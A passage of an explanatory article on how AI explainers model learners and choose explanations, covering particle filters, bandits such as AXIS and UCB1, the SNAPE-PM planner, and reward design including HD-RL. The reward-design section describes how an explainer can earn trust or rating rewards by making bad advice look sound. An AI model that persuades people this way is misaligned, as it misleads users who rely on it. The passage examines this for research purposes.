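(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

This changes which explanation is most useful. Suppose the explainer can either show the robot crossing mud to avoid a long detour or move on to how the robot uses charging stations. The table shows how many more predictions the person would get right after each explanation.

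| Next explanation | Gain if "moderate" | Gain if "never" | Expected gain before the test | Expected gain after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing mud | 0 | 3 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.79 × 3 ≈ 2.4 |
| Charging stations | 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.21 × 2 ≈ 0.4 |

Before the test, the explainer's best choice was to move on to charging stations, but now it should go back to mud. The "moderate" hypothesis still has a probability of 0.21, so if the wrong answer was only a slip, a few correct answers will bring that probability back up.

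The same calculation shows why an explainer learns little from a nod. A person who believes "never" also thinks they have understood, so they might nod 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a person who believes "moderate". After a nod, the probability of "never" only falls from 0.30 to about 0.28. A response is informative to the extent that people with different beliefs would respond differently, so a good test question is one that they would answer differently.

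### Closed-loop teaching

The mud-avoiding robot comes from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), which applies this kind of updating to many hypotheses at once. The robot's reward is −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging its battery and −1 for each action. Learners know that these three things matter, but have to watch the robot to work out how much each one counts.

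The system estimates what a learner believes with a *particle filter*. Each particle is one guess at the three values the learner has in mind, and carries a weight for how plausible that guess is. The filter works in four steps:

1. The system starts with many particles spread over the possible values, assuming only that the learner expects actions to have a cost.
2. Each demonstration sets a limit. A two-action detour around mud, for instance, implies that mud costs at least two actions. Particles that respect the limit are all treated as equally plausible, while the others lose weight exponentially the further they are from it.
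3. A wrong test answer also sets a limit, which the system finds by comparing the learner's path with the correct one. If the learner predicts a four-action detour where the robot would cross the mud, particles with a very high cost for mud gain weight.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the system replaces the set with a new one concentrated around the plausible guesses.

Learners often fail a test on something the system assumed they had just learned. Lee, Admoni and Simmons explain in *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* (2023) that their previous model treated every limit as absolute, so it could not handle two that contradicted each other. The particle filter can shift its weights instead. If an answer fits hardly any of the particles, the system adds new ones among the beliefs that would fit.

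The estimate also helps the system choose demonstrations. It picks several plausible but different particles and works out the path a learner holding each belief would expect. A demonstration is informative if the robot's actual path differs from those expectations.

Lessons begin with demonstrations and a test. If the learner fails, the system shows the correct path, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests again. After a second failure, it gives only tests and corrections until the learner succeeds, on the theory that people learn from being tested.

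Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the teaching with 204 people, 68 in each group. The *open* version showed demonstrations chosen in advance. The *partial* version added tests and corrections, and the *full* version added remedial demonstrations and tests to that. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Everyone learned about the delivery robot and a harder case in which an agent could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. The researchers disguised mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on common sense.

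Afterwards, participants predicted the agent's path in six new environments for each case. The researchers scored them by *regret*, the reward of the best path minus the reward of the path they predicted. Suppose the robot can reach its destination in four actions by crossing mud, for a reward of −4 − 3 = −7, or in six actions by going around, for a reward of −6. A person who predicts the muddy path has a regret of −6 − (−7) = 1. A correct prediction has a regret of 0, and a nearly correct one has a lower regret than a wild guess.

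Average regret was 0.42 with the open version and 0.24 with the full one, a reduction of 43%. Most of the difference came from the skateboard case, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Feedback probably matters more when the material is hard, since people who understand the demonstrations the first time need little remedial teaching.

The result is good evidence for the full method, but not for the particle filter in particular. The partial version had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. If that figure is about right, tests and corrections produced most of the improvement, and remedial teaching added a little. No group received remedial demonstrations chosen without the filter, so it is unclear from this study how much estimating each learner's beliefs helped.

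The improvement did not show in the learners' own ratings. The three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they understood the agent's strategy and whether each demonstration or test had helped. In the skateboard case, learners rated the partial version less usable than the open one, at 2.6 against 3.2 out of 5. Some said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. The researchers suggest that tests may be frustrating when they reveal a gap in understanding and no further teaching follows.

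The filter also assumes that people learn by working out costs and rewards. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 25 learners were asked to explain their predictions, and 15 mostly reasoned this way. Others mainly copied earlier demonstrations, restated the task or described how confused they felt. For someone who copies, the filter may produce a precise estimate of beliefs about costs that the person doesn't hold.

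### Whether a language model uses the answers

A language model can ask questions and read the replies without a particle filter or a list of hypotheses. When Fichtel and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to monitor and scaffold, its questions seem to have encouraged people to say more. They sent it an average of 9.3 messages, compared with 8.2 under the simple instructions, and explained more of the topic back to it, which should have given it better evidence of what they understood.

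This evidence did not lead to higher average scores, and the study cannot show why. The model may have misjudged what people understood, or judged correctly and chosen a poor explanation. With a particle filter, a researcher can inspect the estimate after each answer and compare it with the person's next prediction. The researchers had no such estimate for the language model. The readability of its replies was only an indirect guide, because a person who has misunderstood a rule of Quarto may need an example rather than shorter words.

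Some of the benefit may come from getting people to explain things themselves. With the fuller instructions, people who gave more explanations tended to score higher on the comprehension test, though the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Educational research has found that explaining something to yourself can improve understanding, but people who already understand a topic also find it easier to explain.

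In both groups, people often had to make an extra effort before the model's explanations took account of what they knew. Those who were more motivated at the start also tended to rate the model as more co-constructive. If motivated people volunteer more of their thinking, an explainer that waits for signals will have the least information about the people who are losing interest. It can ask them a test question instead, but each question takes time and patience that could have gone into another explanation.

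## Choosing the next explanation with bandits or planning

Once an explainer has some idea of what a person understands, it has to choose what to show next. Yeung and colleagues used a fixed rule of explaining whichever category the person had predicted worst. An explainer can also search for better choices using bandits, planning or full reinforcement learning. The right method depends on whether the explanations build on one another and whether anyone can predict how much each will help.

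Suppose a website has three explanations of one probability problem, and each visitor reads one of them. The site only needs to find out which explanation helps most, so a bandit is enough. Order matters when teaching a board game, because learners can't follow advice on strategy before they know the rules. If a designer can write down which facts depend on which, and roughly how much an example helps a beginner, a program can calculate a lesson plan. Full reinforcement learning suits the harder case in which order matters and nobody knows the effects of each explanation. It has to learn them by trial and error, so it usually needs the most data.

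### Finding the best explanation in a pool

Many maths problems online come with an answer but no explanation, because teachers rarely have time to write one for each. In *AXIS*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2016) had learners write the explanations instead. One problem was to find the chance of taking a chocolate cookie and then an oatmeal cookie from a jar of five chocolate and three oatmeal cookies. After answering, learners saw the correct answer, 15/56. The system then showed them an earlier learner's explanation to rate, asked them to write their own, or did both.

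A new explanation entered the pool only if it was longer than 60 characters, its writer claimed above-average knowledge of such problems, and the writer thought it was likely to help others. The 150 people who used the system wrote 60 to 72 explanations for each of four problems, and 9 to 12 per problem passed this filter.

To choose from the pool, AXIS uses *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method that tries each explanation about as often as it is likely to be the best. For each explanation, AXIS keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 that represents how helpful the explanation might be. The curve Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b) and narrows as a and b grow. A rating of r out of 10 adds r to a and 10 − r to b.

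New explanations start at Beta(19, 1), as though two people had already rated them 9 and 10. This gives them a high average of 0.95, so the system soon tries them, but a few real ratings can bring the average down. Two ratings of 5, for instance, change the distribution to Beta(29, 11), which has an average of 0.725.

Suppose explanation A has received those two ratings of 5. Explanation B has received two ratings of 8, which puts it at Beta(35, 5), with an average of 0.875. Explanation C is new. For each learner, the system draws a random value from each curve and shows the explanation with the highest draw:

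| Learner | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Shown | Rating | Updated curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | C | 4 | C: Beta(23, 7), average 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 | B | 8 | B: Beta(43, 7), average 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | C | 7 | C: Beta(30, 10), average 0.75 |

Before the third learner arrives, B has the highest average, and its draw will be the highest about 80% of the time. C still has roughly one chance in seven, because its single rating of 4 may have come from an unusual learner. A rule that always showed the explanation with the best average would not have gone back to C as long as B kept getting ratings of 8.

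Williams and colleagues tested the results on 524 other people, who solved the same four problems and then twelve more without feedback. Those who saw explanations selected by AXIS improved by 12 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for people who only practised and saw the answers. Explanations by an experienced instructional designer did not do significantly better. The reward was a rating of helpfulness, and here the highly rated explanations also helped people learn, though such ratings can easily mislead.

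The bandit's contribution is harder to judge. Explanations that the filter had rejected helped no more than practice did, so the filter alone may account for much of the gain. A comparison with random choice among the explanations that passed would have settled this. In the cookie problem, the bandit does seem to have helped. One explanation that passed the filter vaguely told people to "run a trial" until the chocolate cookie came out, and the new participants rated it only 4.2 out of 10, below the 5.2 they gave to one that the filter had rejected. The bandit had already been phasing out the vague explanation in favour of clearer ones.

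AXIS learns from many people but doesn't adapt its choice of explanation to the individual learner, so someone who has just failed three probability problems is as likely to see a given explanation as someone who has solved all three.

### When explanations come in sets

An explainer can also use a bandit to choose several pieces of information at once. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) used one to raise doctors' confidence in a neural network that estimated a heart failure patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors always received information about the network's data and accuracy. The system could then add any combination of three further items, or none, which gave it eight options. The items were a description of how the network was trained, simple linear models that approximated it, and decision trees that did the same. The reward was the doctor's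 confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

The system used UCB1, a bandit method without random draws. In its standard form, UCB1 gives each option this score and picks the highest:

average reward + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of ratings so far and nᵢ is the number for this option. The square root is a bonus for options that few people have seen, and it shrinks as the option gets more ratings.

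Only 14 doctors took part, which is too few for UCB1 to work well. If each doctor rated one set, a set with two ratings would still have a bonus of about 1.6 at the end, even though the ratings were scaled to between 0 and 1. UCB1 would still mostly be trying each set in turn.

Lahav and colleagues also asked 30 machine-learning experts to predict the doctors' confidence. The experts expected the set with everything except the training method to do best, but doctors gave four other sets higher average ratings. The longest set, with all five items, got lower ratings than shorter ones, perhaps because it overloaded people. But there were fewer than two doctors per set on average, so one sceptical doctor could have caused the drop. Lahav and colleagues said they needed more participants to get statistically significant results.

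They kept the order of the items fixed, because counting each order as a separate option would have turned the eight sets into 212 sequences. UCB1 treats options as unrelated, so if doctors preferred to see the accuracy figures before the decision trees, it would have to learn that preference separately for each sequence.

### Taking the case into account

A doctor may need a different explanation for each patient. A *contextual bandit* can allow for this because it observes facts about the situation, called the context, before it chooses. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (Behrens, Teso and Mottin, 2021) proposed a system in which the context is a patient's data and each option is a diagnosis paired with an explanation, such as "pneumonia, because of the fever and dry cough". An expert scores the pair, and the system uses the scores to improve its choices for later patients.

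No expert could score every possible pair for every patient, so the system estimates most scores from similar cases. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a score for each untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Like UCB1, the system then favors options with a high predicted score, high uncertainty or both.

The designer has to define what "similar" means. Behrens and colleagues show that if the system adds the similarity of the patients to the similarity of the explanations, it would rank the explanations in the same order for everyone. If "fever and dry cough" were the best explanation for one patient, it would also be the best for a patient whose only symptom was a rash. Multiplying the two similarities avoids this problem, because a good score then carries over only to similar patients.

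If the measure of similarity is suitable and the expert's standards don't change, an existing theorem guarantees that the system's average shortfall from the best choice will shrink towards zero. In the tests, Behrens and colleagues computed the scores by comparing the system's output with known correct explanations, and no experts took part.

One test used tiny coloured images and two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. Every image either satisfied both rules or broke both, so the system could not tell from the labels which rule the imaginary expert was using. It could learn this from the scores for explanations, and it improved as it received more of them. In another test, on forged and genuine banknotes, the system did about as well when it chose at random.

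In this scheme, the expert already knows the right explanation and the system has to learn it. In an ordinary conversation, the explainee doesn't know the right explanation, so they can't score one for accuracy. A designer could use the explainee's quiz scores as the reward instead, but a contextual bandit would still choose each explanation without accounting for what comes after it.

### Writing down what an explanation does

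A planner can look further ahead because its designer supplies a model of what each explanation does. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) used this approach to explain the board game Quarto. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) gave the system a more detailed model of the person receiving the explanation.

SNAPE-PM stores the game as a network of short facts, such as "Quarto is a board game", and groups related facts into blocks. Each fact has a complexity from 1 to 3, a list of facts the learner should know first, and an estimate from 0 to 1 of how well this learner understands it. After each message, the learner can click a smiley to give positive or negative feedback, type a question or comment, or do nothing. Positive feedback raises the estimate for the fact under discussion, and negative feedback lowers it.

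The system also uses the feedback to update its estimates of four broader features of the learner. It makes these estimates with a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities that connects things the system cannot observe with things it can.

| Feature | What the system infers it from | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in board games | Positive feedback | Whether to compare Quarto with other games |
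| Cognitive load, the strain on working memory | Typing speed and deletions, compared with this person's average, and expertise | How much to say at once |
| Attentiveness | How often the person gives any feedback | How likely a message is to get through |
| Cooperativeness | Typed questions and comments, and attentiveness | How to interpret silence |

Each feature can be low, medium or high, and the probabilities after one message become the starting point for the next. Unlike the delivery robot's particle filter, which estimated what learners believed about the robot's costs, this network estimates what kind of learner the system is talking to. For example, it treats silence from a cooperative person as a sign of understanding, because that person would probably have spoken up if confused.

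The system uses positive feedback as a sign of expertise because, in an earlier study, people who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback. This is weak evidence about any individual. The system will treat someone who clicks the happy face out of politeness as an expert, and may give them harder explanations.

The system then chooses an action, which is what to do, and a move, which is how to do it. It can introduce a new fact with either a plain statement or a comparison, such as pointing out that in chess you choose your own piece. The formulas for how well the learner will understand the fact afterwards are:

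- after a plain statement: ½(1 + αE/c)
- after a comparison: ½(1 + E²/c)

Here E is the learner's estimated expertise from 0 to 1, c is the complexity of the fact, and α is a constant that Robrecht and colleagues set to 0.5. For a fact with a complexity of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Estimated expertise | After a plain statement | After a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.545 |
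| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.820 |

The two moves are equally good when E² = αE, or E = α, so comparisons become the better choice once estimated expertise passes 0.5, whatever the complexity of the fact. The designers chose this threshold, and the system did not learn it from anyone's results, though it makes sense that a comparison with chess helps people who know chess and confuses those who don't.

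The system also limits the total complexity of its next message to 5 × (1 − L), where L is the estimated cognitive load. With a load of 0.6, the limit is 2, which allows two simple facts or one of medium difficulty. The probability that an attempt to clear up a fact will register depends on the person's attentiveness, A. It is (1 + A)/2 for rephrasing the fact or adding a detail, but only A for giving an example or a comparison. When A is 0.6, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6.

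### Planning a block, then planning it again

The system uses these formulas to build a Markov decision process for the current block of facts. The state contains the facts in the block, how well the learner understands those under discussion, any open question and the four features. Each action has its own reward:

| Action | Available moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a fact | Plain statement, comparison | Average understanding of the facts it depends on, minus 1 |
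| Deepen a fact | Rephrase, add detail, give an example, compare | Minus the distance from the last fact discussed, minus 1 |
| Answer a question | Yes or no, confirm by paraphrasing, plain statement | 0 |

Actions that make no sense, such as answering a question nobody asked, earn a large negative reward. If a new fact depends on two others, and understanding of those two is estimated at 0.8 and 0.6, introducing the new fact earns the average minus 1, or −0.3. Deepening the fact just discussed earns −1, and going back to one two links away in the network earns −3. These rewards discourage the system from introducing facts too early or jumping between topics.

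No action earns more than 0, so the system does best by finishing the block in few steps with small penalties. The estimates of understanding determine how many steps it needs. Suppose a fact counts as understood at 0.8. For someone with an expertise of 0.8, a comparison reaches that level at once, whereas a plain statement reaches only 0.7 and requires at least one more step.

To find a good sequence, the system uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out possible futures in simulation. Robrecht and Kopp describe it as four steps that the search repeats many times:

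1. **Selection.** Starting from the present state, the search follows branches it has already explored, balancing those that went well against those it has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a state with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays out what follows with a simple default policy.
4. **Backpropagation.** It passes the result back up the branch, which changes its view of every choice along the way.

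The selection step is itself a bandit problem, and a common version of the search solves it with a variant of UCB1. The search tries its choices on simulated learners rather than real ones, so a bad choice wastes only computing time.

The system can't plan the whole conversation in advance, because each response changes its estimates of the learner. Suppose it explains a fact about Quarto by comparing the game with chess, and the learner clicks the unhappy face. The system lowers its estimate of how well the learner understands that fact. Its estimate of attentiveness rises because the learner responded, and its estimate of expertise drops, say from 0.55 to 0.45, because the response was not positive. The system then builds a new decision process from these estimates and searches again. At an expertise of 0.45, rephrasing the fact would now improve understanding more than another comparison,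 and it is also more likely to succeed.

Robrecht and Kopp call such a decision process *non-stationary* because the effects of the moves change during the conversation. Calculating a complete policy in advance would be impractical, since the system would have to recalculate it every time the partner model changed. Searching one block at a time and considering only the moves that make sense keeps the problem small enough to solve while the learner waits.

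The 2025 version does not include comprehension questions, which Robrecht and colleagues left for later work, so the planner has to rely on whatever feedback the learner volunteers.

### Simulated players and real ones

Robrecht and colleagues first tested SNAPE-PM on simulated learners named after characters from *Harry Potter*. Each learner had a fixed chance of giving feedback and a fixed chance that the feedback would be positive. The system held 140 conversations with each learner. A step in a conversation consisted of one message and any response to it.

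| Simulated learner | Chance of no feedback | Share of feedback that was positive | Average estimated expertise | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 0.79 | 134.8 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 0.61 | 173.1 |
| Harry | 40% | 30% | 0.47 | 375.0 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 0.47 | 481.8 |

With Hermione and Ron, the system mostly introduced new facts, while with Harry and Neville it spent more time going deeper into facts it had already introduced. Neville needed the longest explanations even though he was more attentive than Harry. Their feedback was negative 70% of the time, but Neville gave more of it, so he lowered the system's estimates more often.

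The system favoured comparisons over plain statements for all four learners, and more strongly for those with higher estimated expertise. According to the formulas, plain statements should have had a very slight advantage for Harry and Neville, whose estimated expertise averaged 0.47. However, their estimates varied a good deal around that average, and the two moves are almost equally good so close to 0.5.

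A fifth learner, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps. When she was attentive and her feedback turned mostly negative, the system's estimate of her expertise fell quickly. When she was inattentive and her feedback turned mostly positive, the estimate rose very slowly because she gave no feedback 70% of the time.

These simulations show that the system adapts to different learners, but not that it helps anyone understand more, because the simulated learners had no understanding to improve. Neville, for example, was as likely to respond negatively to a good explanation as to a bad one. Hermione and Neville also typed more often than real users did, in 40% of steps compared with at most about 10% for people who used an earlier version of the system.

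The first evidence about people's understanding came from that earlier version. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023) compared an explainer that adapted throughout the conversation with one whose adaptation was static and one that did not adapt, in an online experiment. Both kinds of adaptation improved general understanding of Quarto, but only continuous adaptation significantly improved deep understanding.

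SNAPE-PM itself has since had a similar test, with 199 people. As *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* reports, the researchers assigned them to three versions:

- The baseline stated every fact once and accepted no feedback.
- The knowledge-adaptive version used feedback to update its estimates of which facts the person understood, but kept the four broader features fixed.
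- The fully adaptive version updated everything.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about the rules and chose moves in game situations. Those who had used the fully adaptive version scored significantly higher than the baseline group on general understanding (p = 0.028) and deep understanding (p = 0.036). The knowledge-adaptive group scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

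The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the broader partner model made the explanations more effective. Testing that requires comparing the two adaptive versions, which did not differ significantly. Their advantage over the baseline could also come from their length, or from giving examples and answering questions, which the baseline could not do. Both adaptive versions averaged about 147 messages, against 80 for the baseline. A fixed explanation of the same length, with examples, might have done just as well.

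People felt more in control with the adaptive explanations but rated the baseline as more consistent. They also considered the baseline better structured than the fully adaptive version. One reason may be that the system sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else without saying why. It did this when the answer was complex and the person had not yet grasped the facts it depended on.

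### When nobody can write the effects down

SNAPE-PM adapts to each learner but carries nothing over to the next. If people needed an expertise of 0.7 to benefit from comparisons, the system would keep using comparisons that confuse learners between 0.5 and 0.7, however many of them it taught. Robrecht and colleagues plan to adjust the Bayesian network using data from real conversations. That would improve the estimates of expertise, but not the formulas for a comparison's effect.

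Full reinforcement learning can learn those effects from experience. It can also apply what it learns from one sequence to others. Suppose a system has ten pieces of evidence to show a doctor, and the effect of each piece depends only on which others the doctor has already seen. There are about 3.6 million possible orders for all ten, and a simple bandit would treat each order as a separate option. With a Markov decision process, the system has to learn only 5,120 effects, one for each piece after each possible set of earlier pieces.

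Even 5,120 is a lot when Lahav and colleagues could recruit only 14 doctors. A designer can make better use of a learned policy by combining it with tree search. Practising on simulated learners would further reduce the need for human participants, but their understanding would have to depend on what they were told, unlike Neville's.

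## Choosing the reward, and training on people's decisions

Every method of choosing explanations needs a score that tells it which ones worked. AXIS used ratings of helpfulness, Lahav and colleagues used doctors' confidence, and Yeung and colleagues used correct predictions of the classifier. A designer can also reward better decisions, or better performance later, when the explainer is no longer there to help. Some researchers reward an explainer when a model listener guesses correctly from its explanation, or when a simulated student goes on to succeed. An explanation can earn any of these rewards without helping much:

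| Reward | What the designer measures | How an explanation can earn it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Being liked | Ratings, or choices between two explanations | It reads well and agrees with what the person already thinks |
| Being trusted | Trust ratings, or how often people follow the model's advice | It makes bad advice look as sound as good advice |
| Making a model predictable | Correct predictions of the model's output | People can predict the model but still follow it when it is wrong |
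| Improving a decision | Correct decisions made with the explanation at hand | It gives away the answer |
| Improving later performance | Correct decisions made afterwards, without help | People improve through practice, and the explanation gets the credit |

### The same explanations under different rewards

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation on several of these measures in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). A simulated AI judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement with either four photographs of meals it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answers and explanations and judged the fat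 content themselves.

| Measure | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust among people predicting the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust among people judging the meals, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements of meals when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements of meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

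If an explainer were rewarded when people correctly predicted the AI's answers, it would have no reason to prefer either kind of explanation. If it were rewarded when people making real decisions trusted the AI, it would learn to list ingredients, and people would accept more of the AI's mistakes. Comparing the photographs made some of those mistakes easy to see, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

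A reward for correct decisions would be slightly higher for photographs than for lists. With the AI right three times in four, people would decide correctly about 74% of the time with photographs and 73% with lists. If the AI were wrong half the time, the gap would widen to 70.5% against 64.5%. An explainer trained on cases where the AI is nearly always right would therefore earn little extra reward for helping people catch the AI's errors.

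Ratings also depend on how researchers collect them. Eight of the 11 people who judged the meals while thinking aloud preferred the photographs, but most people who did the same task in silence preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think harder. Its 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others made people decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate designs, 27% with the others, and 49% with no AI.

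In those cases, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse, but average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the immediate designs and the others. The study therefore suggests that a reward based on ratings would have been poor at identifying the better design, though it does not show that such a reward would have picked the worse one.

In other studies, ratings and performance went together. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. People rated a language model's explanations highest for clarity and trust, and those who saw them were also the most accurate, at 72.5% compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people found explanations that argued both for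 and against the model's answer helpful 72.4% of the time. In those cases, they were also the least likely to trust a wrong answer. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI without making their decisions more accurate. A designer who trains on ratings can't know which of these results to expect.

### Scoring a decision

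To reward decisions directly, a designer has to score each choice in each situation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, the doctor should order the biopsy when the chance of disease is above 50%, and if it is 0.8, when the chance is above 80%. An explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 60% to 70% wouldn't change the decision in either case, so it adds nothing to the reward.

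Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has a model's input and output would learn nothing new from an explanation computed from them, as many explanations are. Such an explanation can help only because real people overlook or misuse some of the information they have. Its practical value is therefore the difference it makes to people's decisions, which researchers can measure only by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

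A reward can be based on the best decision the information allows or on the decision people will actually make. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses the best possible decision. It trains a language model with GRPO to pick out findings in a text that would improve on an existing recommendation.

Suppose an image model estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 40% chance of heart trouble, and the patient does have it. The best decision based on that score alone is "no", which is wrong. If the written report mentions an enlarged heart, and this raises the chance to 70%, the best decision becomes "yes" and the finding gets the full reward of 1. A finding that leaves the chance at 40% gets 0, even if it sounds important. A finding that is not in the report also gets 0. However, the reward is calculated as if the doctor will combine the score and the finding perfectly.

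### Scoring what people can do later

In their 2024 experiments on exercise advice, Buçinca and colleagues combined present and later performance in one reward:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a question about the same concept correctly without help. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. One question was about Daniel, who wants to become more flexible. Suppose recommending the exercises with pilates leads people to the right answer now but teaches them nothing, so that p = 1 and d = 0. Telling them only that pilates improves flexibility might leave them wrong now but right later, so that p = 0 and d = 1. The recommendation gets the higher reward if λ is below 0.5, and the explanation gets it if λ is above 0.5.

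The researchers trained their policies on stored records from 142 people. Each policy chose between giving no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. When the AI was wrong, the policies trained for immediate accuracy often gave no help, which kept people from following bad advice. Some groups scored higher than the AI. But the state given to the policies included whether the AI was right, which a real system would not know. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and the gains would probably be smaller with an imperfect estimate of the AI's uncertainty.

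In the first experiment, with 316 people, participants learned more from the policies trained for later performance than from the policies trained for accuracy, but only if they were less inclined towards effortful thinking. In the second, with 964 people, neither group learned significantly more from them. The researchers suggest that the second experiment gave people help on too few questions for them to learn much.

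The two aims can also conflict. In the second experiment, people less inclined towards effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they followed the AI's mistakes more often.

### Collecting decisions and training a simulator

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a method they call HD-RL to train a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text, using hints about what to look for. The hints therefore explain the text's origin rather than how any model reached a conclusion.

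The method has five steps:

1. **Collect texts.** The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 summarize each one and write a new post of about the same length from the summary. This gave them 4,520 texts, half by people and half by AI.
2. **Write hints.** Three language models wrote lists of two to six hints for each text in the training portion. Every hint had to begin "Look for", and none could give a verdict. The researchers kept the two most different lists for each text.
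3. **Record decisions.** Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 of the texts. After each decision, the website revealed the right answer.
4. **Train a decision simulator.** The simulator takes a text and a list of hints and predicts the chance that a person will answer "AI".
5. **Train the explainer.** Reinforcement learning changes a language model so that it writes hints that, according to the simulator, will lead more people to the right answer.

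The original hints did not help much. People were right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. They recognized 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts.

The wording of the hints may have been part of the problem. One AI-written post described its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint could call this phrase "informal emotive language", which suggests a human, or "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggests an AI. People correctly identified AI texts 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to signs of AI writing, and 37.3% when they pointed to signs of human writing. Some of this gap may come from differences between the texts, because the researchers did not assign the two kinds of hint at random.

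For each text and list of hints, the simulator had only about four decisions to learn from. Training a whole language model on so little data would risk overfitting, or memorizing the examples instead of learning a general pattern. The researchers therefore used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, without changing it. Qwen converts the text and hints into 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each use these numbers to predict the chance that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages their predictions.

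On texts it had not seen in training, the simulator predicted people's answers with 71.0% accuracy. A version that saw the texts without the hints scored 60.8%, so the full simulator had learned something about how hints affect people. Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score for always predicting the majority answer to each text and list of hints. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because if four people had answered each list by tossing coins, the majority answer would still have matched about 69% of the tosses.

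### Turning a prediction into a reward

If q is the predicted chance that a person will decide correctly, the reward for a list of hints is:

r = max(1 + ln q, −5)

The logarithm makes very misleading hints especially costly:

| Predicted chance of a correct decision | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 − 0.223 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.693 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 2.303 | −1.30 |

Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, because each change doubles the chance. The floor of −5 keeps a single extreme prediction from dominating the training, and it applies only when the chance falls below about 0.25%.

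The explainer starts as another copy of Qwen 3.6. It writes eight lists of hints for each text in a separate set of about 1,130. In this version, GRPO also divides the difference between each list's reward and the group's average by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the simulator predicts that one list of hints for the post about the new job will give people a 65% chance of being right and another a 37% chance. Their rewards are 0.57 and 0.01, so training shifts the explainer towards the first.

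Two penalties limit what the explainer can do to raise its reward. The drift penalty grows as its outputs become less like those of the original Qwen, which discourages strange text that happens to score well with the simulator. The length penalty is 0.001 for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a hundred extra tokens lower the reward by 0.1. To offset that, the hints would have to raise the chance of a correct decision from 0.50 to about 0.55.

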